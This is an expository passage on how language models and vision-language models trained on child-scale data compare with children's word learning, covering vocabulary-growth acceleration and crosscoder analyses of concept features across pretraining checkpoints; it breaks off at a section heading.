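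To test whether children need an inborn assumption that different words mean different things in order to learn word meanings, researchers can train a model without that assumption. If the model learns the meanings anyway, they are learnable without the assumption, and if it has no other advantage over a child, children probably don't need the assumption either. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack something else that children have, such as vision. Warstadt and Bowman therefore give successes more weight than failures, and recommend removing models' unfair advantages, above all the amount of text they train on. Even without those advantages, a model's success wouldn't show that children lack the assumption, since they may be born with it but not need it.

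*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) gives more weight to differences between models and people, arguing that traits people don't share with models are more likely to need inborn mechanisms. It found that models stay far more adaptable late in training than people do late in learning, but describes its evidence for inborn mechanisms as weak.

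Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reject the idea that successes count for more. A success means little if a model can pass the test in an unintended way, and they showed that this is often possible with popular grammar tests. One of these, Zorro, uses pairs such as "these dogs can be brown" and "these dog can be brown", and checks whether the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on child-directed speech, with two 5-gram models trained on the same speech, one using words and the other parts of speech. BabyBERTa averaged 79% and the better 5-gram model 63%, but at least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 tests. Simple handwritten rules scored 94%. One test can be passed just by choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the".

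They also argue that a fair comparison should follow the whole course of learning, not just limit a model's training text to the amount a child gets, because children learn different things at different times. One neural network learned to add "-ed" for the past tense only after training on more than 3,000 verbs. Children learn the rule by about age three, when they know around 300 verbs.

Warstadt and Bowman's logic still holds after the critique, but how much evidence each success provides depends on the quality of the test. A success is much stronger evidence if a deliberately impaired model fails the same test, and the best of the picture experiments include such a control.

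### How a model matches words to scenes

A child who hears "banana" in a kitchen can't tell from that one occasion whether the word means the fruit, the bowl or the table. But bananas are more often in view when people say "banana" than at other times, so a learner who keeps track over many occasions could work it out. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Adults and children can do it in the laboratory, but the evidence from real homes is mixed, since homes are cluttered and people often talk about things that aren't there.

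A contrastive vision-language model puts the same idea into practice. An image encoder turns a video frame into a vector (a list of numbers), and a language encoder turns an utterance into a vector of the same length, in the simplest version by averaging the vectors of its words. Training pulls the two vectors together if the frame and the utterance occurred at the same time, and pushes them apart if they didn't. For a batch of $N$ pairs with frame vectors $v_i$ and utterance vectors $u_i$, the loss for matching frames to utterances is

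$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the model has to separate right from wrong pairs. Suppose $\tau = 0.07$ and a frame has a similarity of 0.30 with its own utterance and 0.16 with each of two others. The fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. A second term matches each utterance to the frames in the same way, and the full loss is the average of the two. The model learns very little about "ball" from one pair, because the frame also shows a shoe and a rug. Over many pairs, the loss falls most if the vector for "ball" moves towards what the frames paired with it have in common.

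In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on 61 hours of video from one child aged 6 to 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours and contain 37,500 utterances. The image encoder had learned only from the same child's video, without labels. In the test, the model gets a word and four pictures and picks the picture whose vector is closest to the word's. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

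| Model | Scenes from the child's life (22 words) | New photographs (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with text | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled model received the same frames and utterances, but in mismatched pairs, and it learned nothing useful. The real model's success must therefore come from words and objects occurring together. This is good evidence that a learner can begin to learn word meanings without built-in assumptions about them.

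The model came close to CLIP on familiar scenes, but it was far behind on new photographs of single objects on a white background, where it got more than half the trials right for only 16 of the 64 words. It also confused "hand" with sand, because people mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand.

The model had some advantages over a child. It was trained on transcripts with the words already separated, it went through the same data many times, and its images came from a camera worn by a child who had already chosen what to look at. But it received only still frames, which Vong and colleagues expect to matter for verbs, and it could not act on anything.

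### From one child to forty-eight

The result might have depended on that one child. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original one, and trained separate models for each child. When tested on 41 words using scenes from the same child's life, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The child whose model scored lowest often wore the camera while both parents discussed something out of view.

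More video from the first child helped little. With about 3.5 times as much data, accuracy on the original 22 words rose from 61.6% to 63.2%. CLIP reaches only 66.7% on that test, though, so there wasn't much room to improve.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, published by Frank's group in October 2026, uses far more data, with 2,441 hours of mostly English-language video from 48 children. Frank's team paired each utterance with the video frame closest to its midpoint, which gave about 1.7 million pairs. They kept the image encoder fixed while the model learned words, so they could swap encoders and see how much the quality of vision matters. Some encoders had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others only from the children's videos.

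In a test on 60 common objects, the model picked the right photograph 81.6% of the time with the best internet-trained encoder. With encoders trained on the children's videos, it did better than chance but far worse than that at every amount of data. Both kinds of encoder could sort the test photographs, each a clean picture of one object, into categories almost perfectly, but the child-trained ones were much less useful for learning words from cluttered scenes. The internet-trained encoders also did better when the test used frames from the children's own videos, so their advantage didn't come from the style of the test pictures.

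The model with good vision learns from words like those a child hears, but its vision was trained on 1.7 billion curated photographs, far more than any child sees. Children may get good vision partly through evolution, or learn it before or along with their first words. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) found the same weakness in standard vision-language models. These models scored near chance on word tests after training on head-camera video, while the same designs scored close to CLIP after training on well-matched images and captions.

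Matching also mattered within the children's recordings. Frank's team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial AI model, to rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame. It judged that 10% did, though a check against human ratings suggests that the true share is nearer 16%. Training on only the roughly 172,000 pairs that Gemini judged to match gave 88.8% accuracy, better than training on all 1.7 million. Removing those pairs from the full set greatly lowered accuracy. Most of what people say around a child therefore does little to teach this kind of model the names of things. It made no real difference whether a given amount of data came from a few children or many.

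### How the scaled-up model compares with real children

To compare the model with toddlers, Frank's team took the 40 test words that also appear on the CDI form for younger children. They assumed that a child who knows a word picks the right picture and that any other child guesses. If 40% of children know a word, the expected score is 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. They converted the model's data into time by assuming 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour, so all 1.7 million pairs amount to about seven months of experience.

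One-year-olds have had more experience than this, yet they know few of the 40 words. During the second year, their scores climb much more steeply than the model's. The model starts learning words from very little data and improves gradually. The comparison is rough because the children's scores come from parents' reports while the model's come from a picture test, and because the model was trained on the same pairs up to 20 times.

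LEVANTE, a set of tests for children aged 5 to 12, offers a harder comparison with real test scores. The team used results from 145 English-speaking children on its 159-word vocabulary test. The model scored only 48%, and the children's scores again rose much more steeply with experience than the model's. Seventeen of the words never occurred in the transcripts, but this explains only part of the low score, since getting all 17 right instead of guessing would have added about eight percentage points.

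Frank's team also examined which words the model represents as similar. For nine of ten CDI categories, such as animals or clothing, words in the same category had more similar vectors than expected by chance. But the similarities correlated at no more than 0.31 with adults' judgments of how related two nouns are, and considerably less when the comparison included other words. Word2vec, a simple text-only model trained on the same utterances, reached 0.45. The vision-based similarities were still related to human judgments after the team removed what text could explain, so pictures did add some information. Even for nouns, though, what people say around a word reveals more about its relations to other words than what is in view. Pictures would probably help even less with "fair" or "harm", which don't name visible objects.

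### What text from children's homes can teach

Other researchers leave out the pictures and ask how much models can learn from the words alone. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. The largest set of transcripts from one family had about 725,000 tokens, and all 20 sets together had 2.8 million. The table shows how one model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, did on four tests.

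| Test | Average of single-family models | All families together | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro) | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Similarity of word meanings (correlation with people) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Passing properties from a category to its members | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Everyday world knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

Each doubling of the amount of text raised grammar scores by roughly the same amount. Going from the average family's text to the text from all 20 families takes a little over four doublings, and each added nearly three percentage points. Scores on the tests of meaning rose much less, and world knowledge scores hardly changed. The grammar result needs some caution because a 5-gram model scored 63% on the same test, Zorro, after training on a few million words of speech to children.

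All four scores did rise when Feng and colleagues trained models on 10 million to 200 million words of dialogue between children and adults that GPT-4 had written. They suggest that these dialogues are richer and more varied than real talk at home. However, even the smallest dialogue set was much larger than the largest family collection, so the difference may come from the amount of text instead of its quality.

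Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, the researchers measured 175 properties of the transcripts. Good predictors of the scores included how strongly neighbouring words depend on each other and how varied the sequences of word types are. But some of the best predictors, such as the number of words the child or caregiver said, mostly reflect the amount of text. With only 25 sets of training data for 175 properties, these results are better for suggesting hypotheses than for settling which kind of talk teaches best.

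The study also compared the models with the vocabularies of the children in the recordings. The probability the models assigned to a word was related to the age at which children start saying it, but predicted that age no better than the word's frequency did. The analysis pooled the children's data, so it doesn't show that a model trained on one family's speech predicts what that family's own child will learn.

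In an earlier study, *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake trained six model designs on speech to each of three children, with 212,000 to 240,000 tokens per child. The models scored 64% to 70% on Zorro, compared with 57% to 62% for models trained on a similar amount of Wikipedia. Nouns and verbs formed separate clusters in the models' word vectors, as did animals, clothing and body parts. The models were weak at matching verbs to subjects, especially when a clause came between them, as in "the friend that you know was smart".

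These scores are higher than the 58% that Feng and colleagues' GPT-2 reached on their largest single family, even though that family had three times as much text. The two studies used different versions of Zorro, and Qin's team used human transcripts, treated each whole word as one token and tuned the training settings extensively. Such choices can evidently matter as much as having several times more data, so a model's low score on a single family's data is weak evidence of what a child could learn in that family.

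### Whether speech to children makes verbs easier

Verbs are a good test of text-only learning because their meanings are often hard to see. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, conversation between adults, mixed written English and Wikipedia. They then tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a real sentence, such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool", than to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit".

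The model trained on speech to children chose the right verb 92.9% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the word order in every training sentence, its accuracy fell by 13 points. Models trained on adult conversation lost about the same amount, and those trained on written collections lost one to three points more. Speech to children thus had no special advantage over other speech. The model still got about 80% right after scrambling, so it could choose most verbs just from the words that appear with them.

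In all four collections, replacing some of the words around the verbs harmed verb learning less than scrambling the sentences did. Padovani and colleagues conclude that verb learning depends more on sentence structure than on which words occur together. But in speech to children, the two changes weren't equal in size, because the researchers replaced only about 10% of the words, while scrambling affected whole sentences.

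The models also learned to choose verbs before they learned to make them agree with their subjects. After one pass through the speech to children, the model chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but got agreement right less than 60% of the time. This gap was largest and lasted longest in models trained on speech to children. Subject-verb agreement is only one part of grammar, and a hard one for small models, so another test of grammar might show a different order.

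### Differences that childlike input does not remove

Childlike input narrows the gap between models and children most clearly for the names of visible things. A model trained on pictures as well as text can connect the word "ball" to pictures of balls, which a text-only model can't do. But these experiments mostly test common nouns, so they don't show whether seeing things would also make a model learn "ball" before "the", as children do.

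Other differences persist when models train on a realistic amount of data. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested models on binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. With 10 million words of training text, the models beat chance, as four-year-olds do. With 100 million words, they levelled off at about 75%, while children reach 90% by age six.

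Differences also remain when children and networks get nearly the same lesson. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories, such as "modi", to 24 children aged five to seven and to a set of image networks. Each category was defined by shape, size or pattern. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, with one, three or all six pairs labelled. With one labelled pair and pictures that were easy to compare, children found all the members of categories defined by shape but only 69% for size, while the networks scored 53% for shape and 91% for size. More labels raised the networks' score for shape to 80% but did not reliably help the children overall.

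The lessons differed slightly, because only the networks were told whether each unlabelled pair belonged together. The children also had years of practice at naming things by shape, so the experiment can't separate inborn preferences from learned ones.

None of these models takes part in a conversation. Toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, and the more sensitive ones tend to learn words faster. This sensitivity may help them pick out the small share of utterances that refer to something in view. In the October 2026 study, another AI system had to pick out those utterances for the model, and Frank's team would like to see models that learn to do this themselves.

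## Whether learning speeds up with experience

At first, most children add only a few new words a month, but by their second birthday they say about 300 on average. Psychologists have long argued about whether this growth means that children become better at learning words. Language models are a useful comparison because they learn thousands of words without anything in them maturing as a child's brain does.

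### The vocabulary spurt

Many textbooks describe a vocabulary spurt, a switch from slow to fast word learning that supposedly happens when a child can say about 50 words. One popular explanation was a "naming insight", when the child realises that things have names. Other explanations were that the child develops better concepts of objects or becomes able to pick words out of running speech.

In *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (2004), Ganger and Brent objected that researchers had counted almost any increase as a spurt, such as learning ten new words in two and a half weeks. Anyone who knows 60,000 words at 18 must have learned at least that fast at some point. Ganger and Brent instead looked for a transition between two distinct rates of learning. For each of 38 children, they compared an S-shaped curve, which has such a transition, with a curve that speeds up gradually. The S-shaped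 curve fitted better for only five children. In *Modelling vocabulary growth from birth to young adulthood* (2009), Moore and ten Bosch likewise found that a single growth function described data from almost 1,800 children quite well.

Spurts are more common under a looser definition. *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* (2024) reports a spurt in 76% of 45 infants learning English, French or both. Infants who heard more of a language had earlier spurts in it, and bilingual infants were less likely to have a spurt in their weaker language. The insight that things have names should help with both languages at once, so these results suggest that the timing of a spurt depends more on accumulated experience than on that insight.

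### How vocabulary can accelerate when the learner doesn't change

A child's vocabulary would grow faster and faster even if the child's learning never improved, so vocabulary size alone can't show whether learning speeds up with experience. *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) demonstrated this with a simulated learner and 10,000 words. Each word gains one point at every time step, and the learner acquires the word when its points reach a threshold set for that word. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 4,000 points, so there are a few easy words and many harder ones. With a standard deviation of 1,000 points (an invented figure), the learner would know 228 words at step 2,000, 1,587 at step 3,000 and 5,000 at step 4,000.

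Vocabulary growth will accelerate in any learner that works on many words at once, if there are fewer easy words than moderately hard ones. In McMurray's simulations, it accelerated even when each newly learned word made the remaining words harder to learn, and also when word difficulty was based on the frequencies of the 2,000 most common English words. Children may still have a naming insight or some other special mechanism, but accelerating vocabulary growth is not evidence for one.

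### Frank's accelerating accumulator

Frank looks at how quickly individual words go from unlikely to likely as a child gets older. He uses a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing test results, which gives each child an ability $\theta_i$ and each word a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that child $i$ says word $j$ at age $t$ is

$$P_{ij}(t) = \frac{e^{\theta_i(t)-\delta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i(t)-\delta_j}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H$$

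The difficulty $\delta_j$ covers everything that makes a word hard, including its rarity, and the data determine its value. $\xi_i$ is the child's efficiency, which combines how much language the child hears with how much the child learns from it. Age $t$ is in months, and $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, at which the middle term is zero. $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets to 365 for every child. Changing $H$ shifts all abilities by the same amount, so it does not affect the shape of growth.

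The exponent $\kappa_i$ (kappa) determines whether learning speeds up with experience. In this model, the odds that a child says a word (the probability that the child says it divided by the probability that the child doesn't) are proportional to $t^{\kappa}$. If kappa is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the child's total experience, and Frank calls this a pure accumulator. If kappa is above 1, each month adds more to the odds than the month before. Age can stand in for experience here because, in four sets of recordings, the amount of speech children heard per hour hardly changed as they got older.

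Suppose a child has an even chance of saying "shoe" at 18 months. When the child's age doubles to 36 months, the odds double if kappa is 1, and the probability rises to 67%. If kappa is 10.6, the odds rise by a factor of $2^{10.6}$, or about 1,550, and the child is almost certain to say the word. The child would reach a 95% chance by 24 months with a kappa of 10.6, but not until 28 years of age with a kappa of 1.

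### What the children's records show

The data are parents' checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, with at least three checklists per child. Three of the five datasets are in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. The estimates of kappa range from 10.6 in one American dataset to 13.3 in the Norwegian one. They barely changed when Frank used only some of the words on the checklists, such as the easier or harder half.

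He also compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table shows how far each simpler model's log probability for held-out answers fell below the full model's in the largest and smallest datasets. A larger shortfall means worse predictions.

| Model | Shortfall, Norwegian (792 children) | Shortfall, Japanese (96 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa fixed at 1, all children alike | 130,396 | 24,628 |
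| Kappa free, all children alike | 70,888 | 7,923 |
| Kappa free, children differ in efficiency | 5,702 | 761 |
| Children differ in efficiency and in kappa | 0 | 0 |

The fixed model fails badly because it can't reproduce how quickly words go from rare to common among children. It puts ages of acquisition anywhere from 5 to 254 months (about 21 years), compared with 14 to 35 months in the full model.

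An individual child's kappa is much harder to measure than the average kappa across children. For each of 371 Norwegian children, Frank used earlier checklists to predict one filled in three months later. Giving each child a separate kappa instead of a shared one made the predictions worse when there were two earlier checklists, and no better when there were five. The model with a shared kappa predicted better than the pure accumulator for 92% of the children with five earlier checklists.

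If learning accelerates, children should need to hear later words fewer times. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Psychologists call learning from so few examples fast mapping. To estimate how many times children hear a word before they say it, Frank multiplied the number of words a child hears in a month (about 561,000) by the age in months at which children first say the word and by the word's share of all words. For a hypothetical word that makes up one in every 10,000 words and that children first say at 20 months, this gives about 1,100 exposures.

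In every class of words, children learned the later-acquired words after far fewer exposures, but the pattern was much clearer for nouns than for the rest. Age of acquisition accounted for 38% of the variation in exposures among nouns, 13% among function words, 7% among action words and 3% among descriptive words. The choice of words on the checklist may also contribute to the pattern, because a rare word that took thousands of exposures to learn would hardly ever appear in a toddler's speech and so would be unlikely to be included.

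### The same measurement in language models

For language models, Frank fitted S-curves to each word's surprisal, as Chang and Bergen did, and treated the slope of the curve as the equivalent of kappa. A slope of 1 means that doubling the training data doubles the ratio of the improvement a model has already made on a word to the improvement it has left to make. A model halfway to its best surprisal for "shoe" would then be two-thirds of the way there after twice as much data.

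The models were GPT-2 networks with 124 million parameters, trained on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. Frank first followed single models through repeated passes over all 24 million words. The slopes for 609 checklist words clustered around 1. But rereading the same text differs from getting new experience, and the training updates shrank during each run, which could hide an acceleration. He therefore trained another 180 models from scratch, ten on each of 18 collections ranging from half a million to 24 million words. The slopes for these models showed no acceleration either.

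The result doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-2 or to training on speech to children. Chang and Bergen's four models, which learned from books and Wikipedia, had similar slopes when Frank reanalysed them. He also trained 576 models on samples of two other text collections to see whether different input would make models vary as much as children do, but the models' slopes still varied far less than children's.

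### Proportional return on data

Slopes for single words leave open how much a learner gains overall from more data. For language models, scaling laws describe this. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's loss to the amount of data or computation. Frank uses the form

$$L(D) = E + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the number of words in the training data and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much data the model had. $B$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The proportional return is the rate at which more data removes the loss above $E$, relative to how much of it is left:

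$$\gamma = -\frac{1}{L-E}\,\frac{dL}{d\ln D} = \beta$$

For the models trained on CHILDES, $\beta$ is about 0.32, so each doubling of the data removes about 20% of the remaining loss, whether the training text grows from half a million words to one million or from 12 million to 24 million. The absolute gains get smaller because less loss remains each time. Under any power law, each doubling removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, so the finding is that a power law fits these models extremely well ($R^2 = 0.998$).

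To calculate a return for children, Frank defines a child's loss as the average of $-\log p$ over the words on the checklist, where $p$ is the probability that the child says the word. The proportional return is then

$$\gamma_i = \kappa_i\,\frac{\text{mean}(1-p)}{\text{mean}(-\log p)}$$

The fraction is 0.39 if every word has a probability of 10% and 0.95 if every word has a probability of 90%, so the return must increase somewhat. But a child with a kappa of 1 could never have a return above 1, while with a kappa of 10.6 the return rises from about 4 to about 10 between those two points.

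### Why children might speed up

The best evidence that children become faster learners comes from adopted children. Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2012) followed nine children whom American families had adopted from abroad at preschool age, along with 14 children adopted as infants. The preschoolers were about four years old when they started learning English, and most soon stopped using their first language. Once they knew about 20 English words, the preschoolers at first learned 85 words a month, and the infants learned 23. Only the infants sped up after that.

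This is a problem for explanations based only on accumulated exposure. The preschoolers had heard less English than the infants had when they began to speak it, so Snedeker and colleagues argue that on McMurray's account the preschoolers should have started more slowly and then accelerated. Knowledge of English can't explain their fast start either. Older children may have better memories, or need fewer examples to connect a word with its meaning. But the preschoolers had also already learned one language, and the study can't separate the effects of that experience from those of maturation.

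The older children went through much the same stages as the infants, only faster. They began with social words and single-word utterances, then added nouns, and later a growing share of verbs. Coffey and Snedeker (2024), in *Disentangling the roles of age and knowledge in early language acquisition*, matched 53 adopted preschoolers with 53 infants who had English vocabularies of the same size, and confirmed the similarity for individual words: frequency and imageability interacted in the same way in both groups. Which words a child learns next therefore seems to depend mainly on how much of the language the child knows, while the speed of learning depends more on age or earlier experience.

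Some words were exceptions. Relative to vocabulary size, preschoolers picked up words such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow" about four times as fast as infants, and words for feelings and behaviour almost twice as fast. Infants hear plenty of talk about the past and future, so they probably have trouble working out what the time words mean.

Recognising familiar words faster could also help children learn new ones. A child who recognises "ball" quickly in "Can you put the ball in the crate?" has more time to work out what "crate" means. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* uses eye-tracking data from 2,555 children to show that children recognise familiar words faster and more accurately as they get older. Those who were faster at the start had larger vocabularies, and in one analysis their vocabularies also grew faster.

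However, the study estimated zero link between how much children's recognition speed improved and how fast their vocabulary grew. When it fitted an S-shaped growth curve in a second analysis, initial speed affected the curve's position but had no clear effect on its steepness. Quick recognition therefore looks more like a lasting advantage of some children than the cause of acceleration, although too few children had enough repeated measurements to rule out a link.

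Children may also learn how to learn words. After learning many names for objects, they tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape, which is called the shape bias. A child who has it can learn from one cup that "cup" also covers cups of other colours and sizes. Children also tend to assume that an unfamiliar word refers to the object they have no name for, and they use grammar to narrow down what a new verb could mean. Frank considers such learned strategies, along with maturation, a likely source of acceleration. The adopted preschoolers could have brought a shape bias from their first language, but not knowledge of English grammar.

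Learning some words can make others easier to learn without causing vocabulary growth to accelerate, though. Frank points to earlier simulations in which known words helped with new ones. This help changed the timing of the acceleration and the shape of the growth curve, but it didn't create acceleration where the word difficulties alone would have produced none.

The effect of richer interaction is harder to assess. Parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and presenting text to language models in order of age or difficulty hasn't improved their performance. Frank takes this as evidence against explanations based on simple changes in the amount or order of speech. But older toddlers, unlike the GPT-2 models, can ask questions and steer a conversation towards what they want to know, which may make each sentence they hear more useful.

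### How much of the gap is acceleration

Frank's estimates come from parents' reports of what children say. Children get better at pronouncing words during the same months, and some become more willing to talk, so a steep rise in the number of words they say could partly reflect these changes rather than faster word learning. The same problem affects the adoption study, because the preschoolers could already speak in sentences of four or five words in their first language. Repeating the analysis with the words children understand would help, if parents could report comprehension reliably enough.

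Children's and models' slopes are also hard to compare because kappa describes a child's progress across words, while a model's slope describes a single word. Frank addressed this by fitting the type of curve used for models to the share of children who had not yet said each word. The median slopes were between 6.3 and 10.2 for children and 1.16 for language models. Pooling children who learn a word at different ages flattens the curve, and after he corrected for this, the children's values were close to the original estimates.

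Even this comparison measures children by whether they say a word, which is yes or no, and models by surprisal, which can fall gradually. If evidence for a word built up at a constant rate and a child started saying the word once the evidence reached a fixed threshold, the child would go from never saying it to saying it in a single day. The fitted kappa would then be very large even though learning hadn't sped up. Models could have steep curves for the same reason if they were scored on whether their surprisal had fallen below a cutoff.

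In real data, unpredictable differences between children and words blur the threshold. Frank's equations assume a fixed amount of blur. If the true blur is $s$ times that amount on the log scale, constant accumulation produces an estimated kappa of $1/s$. A kappa of 11 would therefore require an $s$ of 0.09. Children would then differ in their overall pace by only 15% to 23% (one standard deviation), yet the amount of speech they hear already differs by about 70%. Constant accumulation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the true acceleration could be well below 11. The model with kappa fixed at 1 fits poorly, but we can't tell from this how much learning accelerates, because that model also fixes the blur.

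Language models can also learn a word without any change to their weights. If a prompt explains an invented word, a capable model can use it correctly in its reply. Frank notes that this ability usually emerges only after far more training data than a child gets, and that models may need extra training on many small word-learning tasks to learn well from few examples in the prompt. His slopes measure what models gain from their training text, so they don't measure how well models learn words from a prompt.

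Later checkpoints of a model could need fewer examples in the prompt to use a new word, even if the model's proportional return on training data stayed constant. The model would then have become a better learner in a sense close to fast mapping. Frank didn't test whether this happens. Such learning would still differ from a child's in that the model loses the word when the prompt is gone, while the preschooler still knows "ibex" the day after the zoo.

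## How concept features form inside a model during pretraining

Most of the dates so far for when models learn words come from the models' output. Surprisal can show when a model starts to predict "dogs" well, but not when it forms an internal feature for plural nouns or animals. To work out when a feature formed, researchers have to find it at one checkpoint and recognise it at the next, after training has changed the weights that produce it.

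Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint doesn't reliably track features through training. The order of an autoencoder's entries is arbitrary, so entry 512 at one checkpoint doesn't correspond to entry 512 at another. Matching entries by what they respond to is unreliable too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted autoencoders with about 131,000 entries to one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and changed only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Comparing two checkpoints this way would make most features seem to vanish and new ones seem to appear, even if the model hadn't changed.

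The problem is smaller for the features that matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features which reappear with different starting values carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict tokens. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms. But the model's own directions can also move between checkpoints. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe or autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint therefore works less well at another.

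### How a crosscoder follows a feature

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by using one list of features for all checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method to compare a model's layers, and to compare models with each other. To apply it to training, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint. If $a^c(x)$ is the list of activations for token $x$ at checkpoint $c$, the basic crosscoder computes

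$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_e^c\, a^c(x) + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^c(x) = W_d^c f(x) + b_d^c$$

The feature values $f(x)$ are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own decoder $W_d^c$, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations. Column $i$ of the decoder, written $d_i^c$, is the direction that represents feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The loss is

$$L = \sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat{a}^c(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

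The first term is the reconstruction error, as before. The second penalises each feature in proportion to its value times the sum of its decoder norms (the lengths $\lVert d_i^c\rVert$) over the checkpoints. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on some token, and its decoder norms at three checkpoints are 0, 0.5 and 1.5. It then contributes vectors of length 0, 1 and 3 to the three reconstructions, and its penalty adds $4\lambda$ to the loss.

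In a crosscoder, the norm of a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there. If the activations at an early checkpoint contain no trace of the feature, a long decoder vector would worsen the reconstruction and raise the penalty, so training shrinks the vector to almost nothing. The loss does not tie a feature's direction at one checkpoint to its direction at the next. The crosscoder treats a feature as the same one as long as it responds to the same text, so researchers can study how its direction drifts between checkpoints.

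However, the feature values pool information from all checkpoints, so a feature can be active on a token because of what a late checkpoint represents. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked the decoder norms by training probes to predict whether a feature was active from a single checkpoint's activations. The probes' errors correlated with the norms at −0.87 on average, so features with longer decoder vectors tended to be easier to read from the activations. This check matters because decoder norms can mislead in crosscoders that span layers. *fmxcoders* reports that these norms spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers determine whether a typical feature is active.

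### Features present from the start and features that emerge

Ge's team fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including 20 from before step 10,000 to capture early changes in detail. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features, for a model whose activation lists have only 768 numbers.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some were present in the untrained network, because even random weights give different tokens different activations, which a crosscoder can detect. The norms of these features suddenly dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. The others emerged around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens or 0.7% of the run, and peaked at various later points.

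The directions of emergent features also turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly orthogonal to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled the directions from just after the turn. The sharp turn is weaker evidence of reorganisation than it seems, because emergent features have very small norms before step 1,000 and their early directions may be mostly noise. Either way, researchers could not expect a probe fitted to such a feature at step 512 to work later.

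Most features last once they form. Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which each feature's norm exceeded a threshold, and most emergent features did so at over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appears at step 1,000 must be present at nearly all of them to exceed 60%.

The results were similar for Pythia models with other random seeds, a GPT-2 model, a crosscoder fitted to different text, and one fitted to only half the checkpoints. The estimate of "around step 1,000" is imprecise, though, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* provides a second estimate from a different part of the model, the output weights, which turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token. It fits a crosscoder to these weights and finds that they reorganise most between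 steps 512 and 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. By step 1,000, probes on the output weights of Pythia-160M could identify all 35 broad categories of word meaning that the study tested, such as nouns for animals.

The timing may depend on the training setup. In Pythia, the reorganisation coincides with the end of warm-up, the period in which the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) gradually increases. Halving the warm-up in small test models didn't change when their output features typically peaked, but a higher learning rate for the output weights made them peak earlier. In OLMo-2-7B, a newer model, the output weights developed more gradually, and the study could not clearly distinguish the model's early peak in reorganisation from chance.

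### Whether complex features come later

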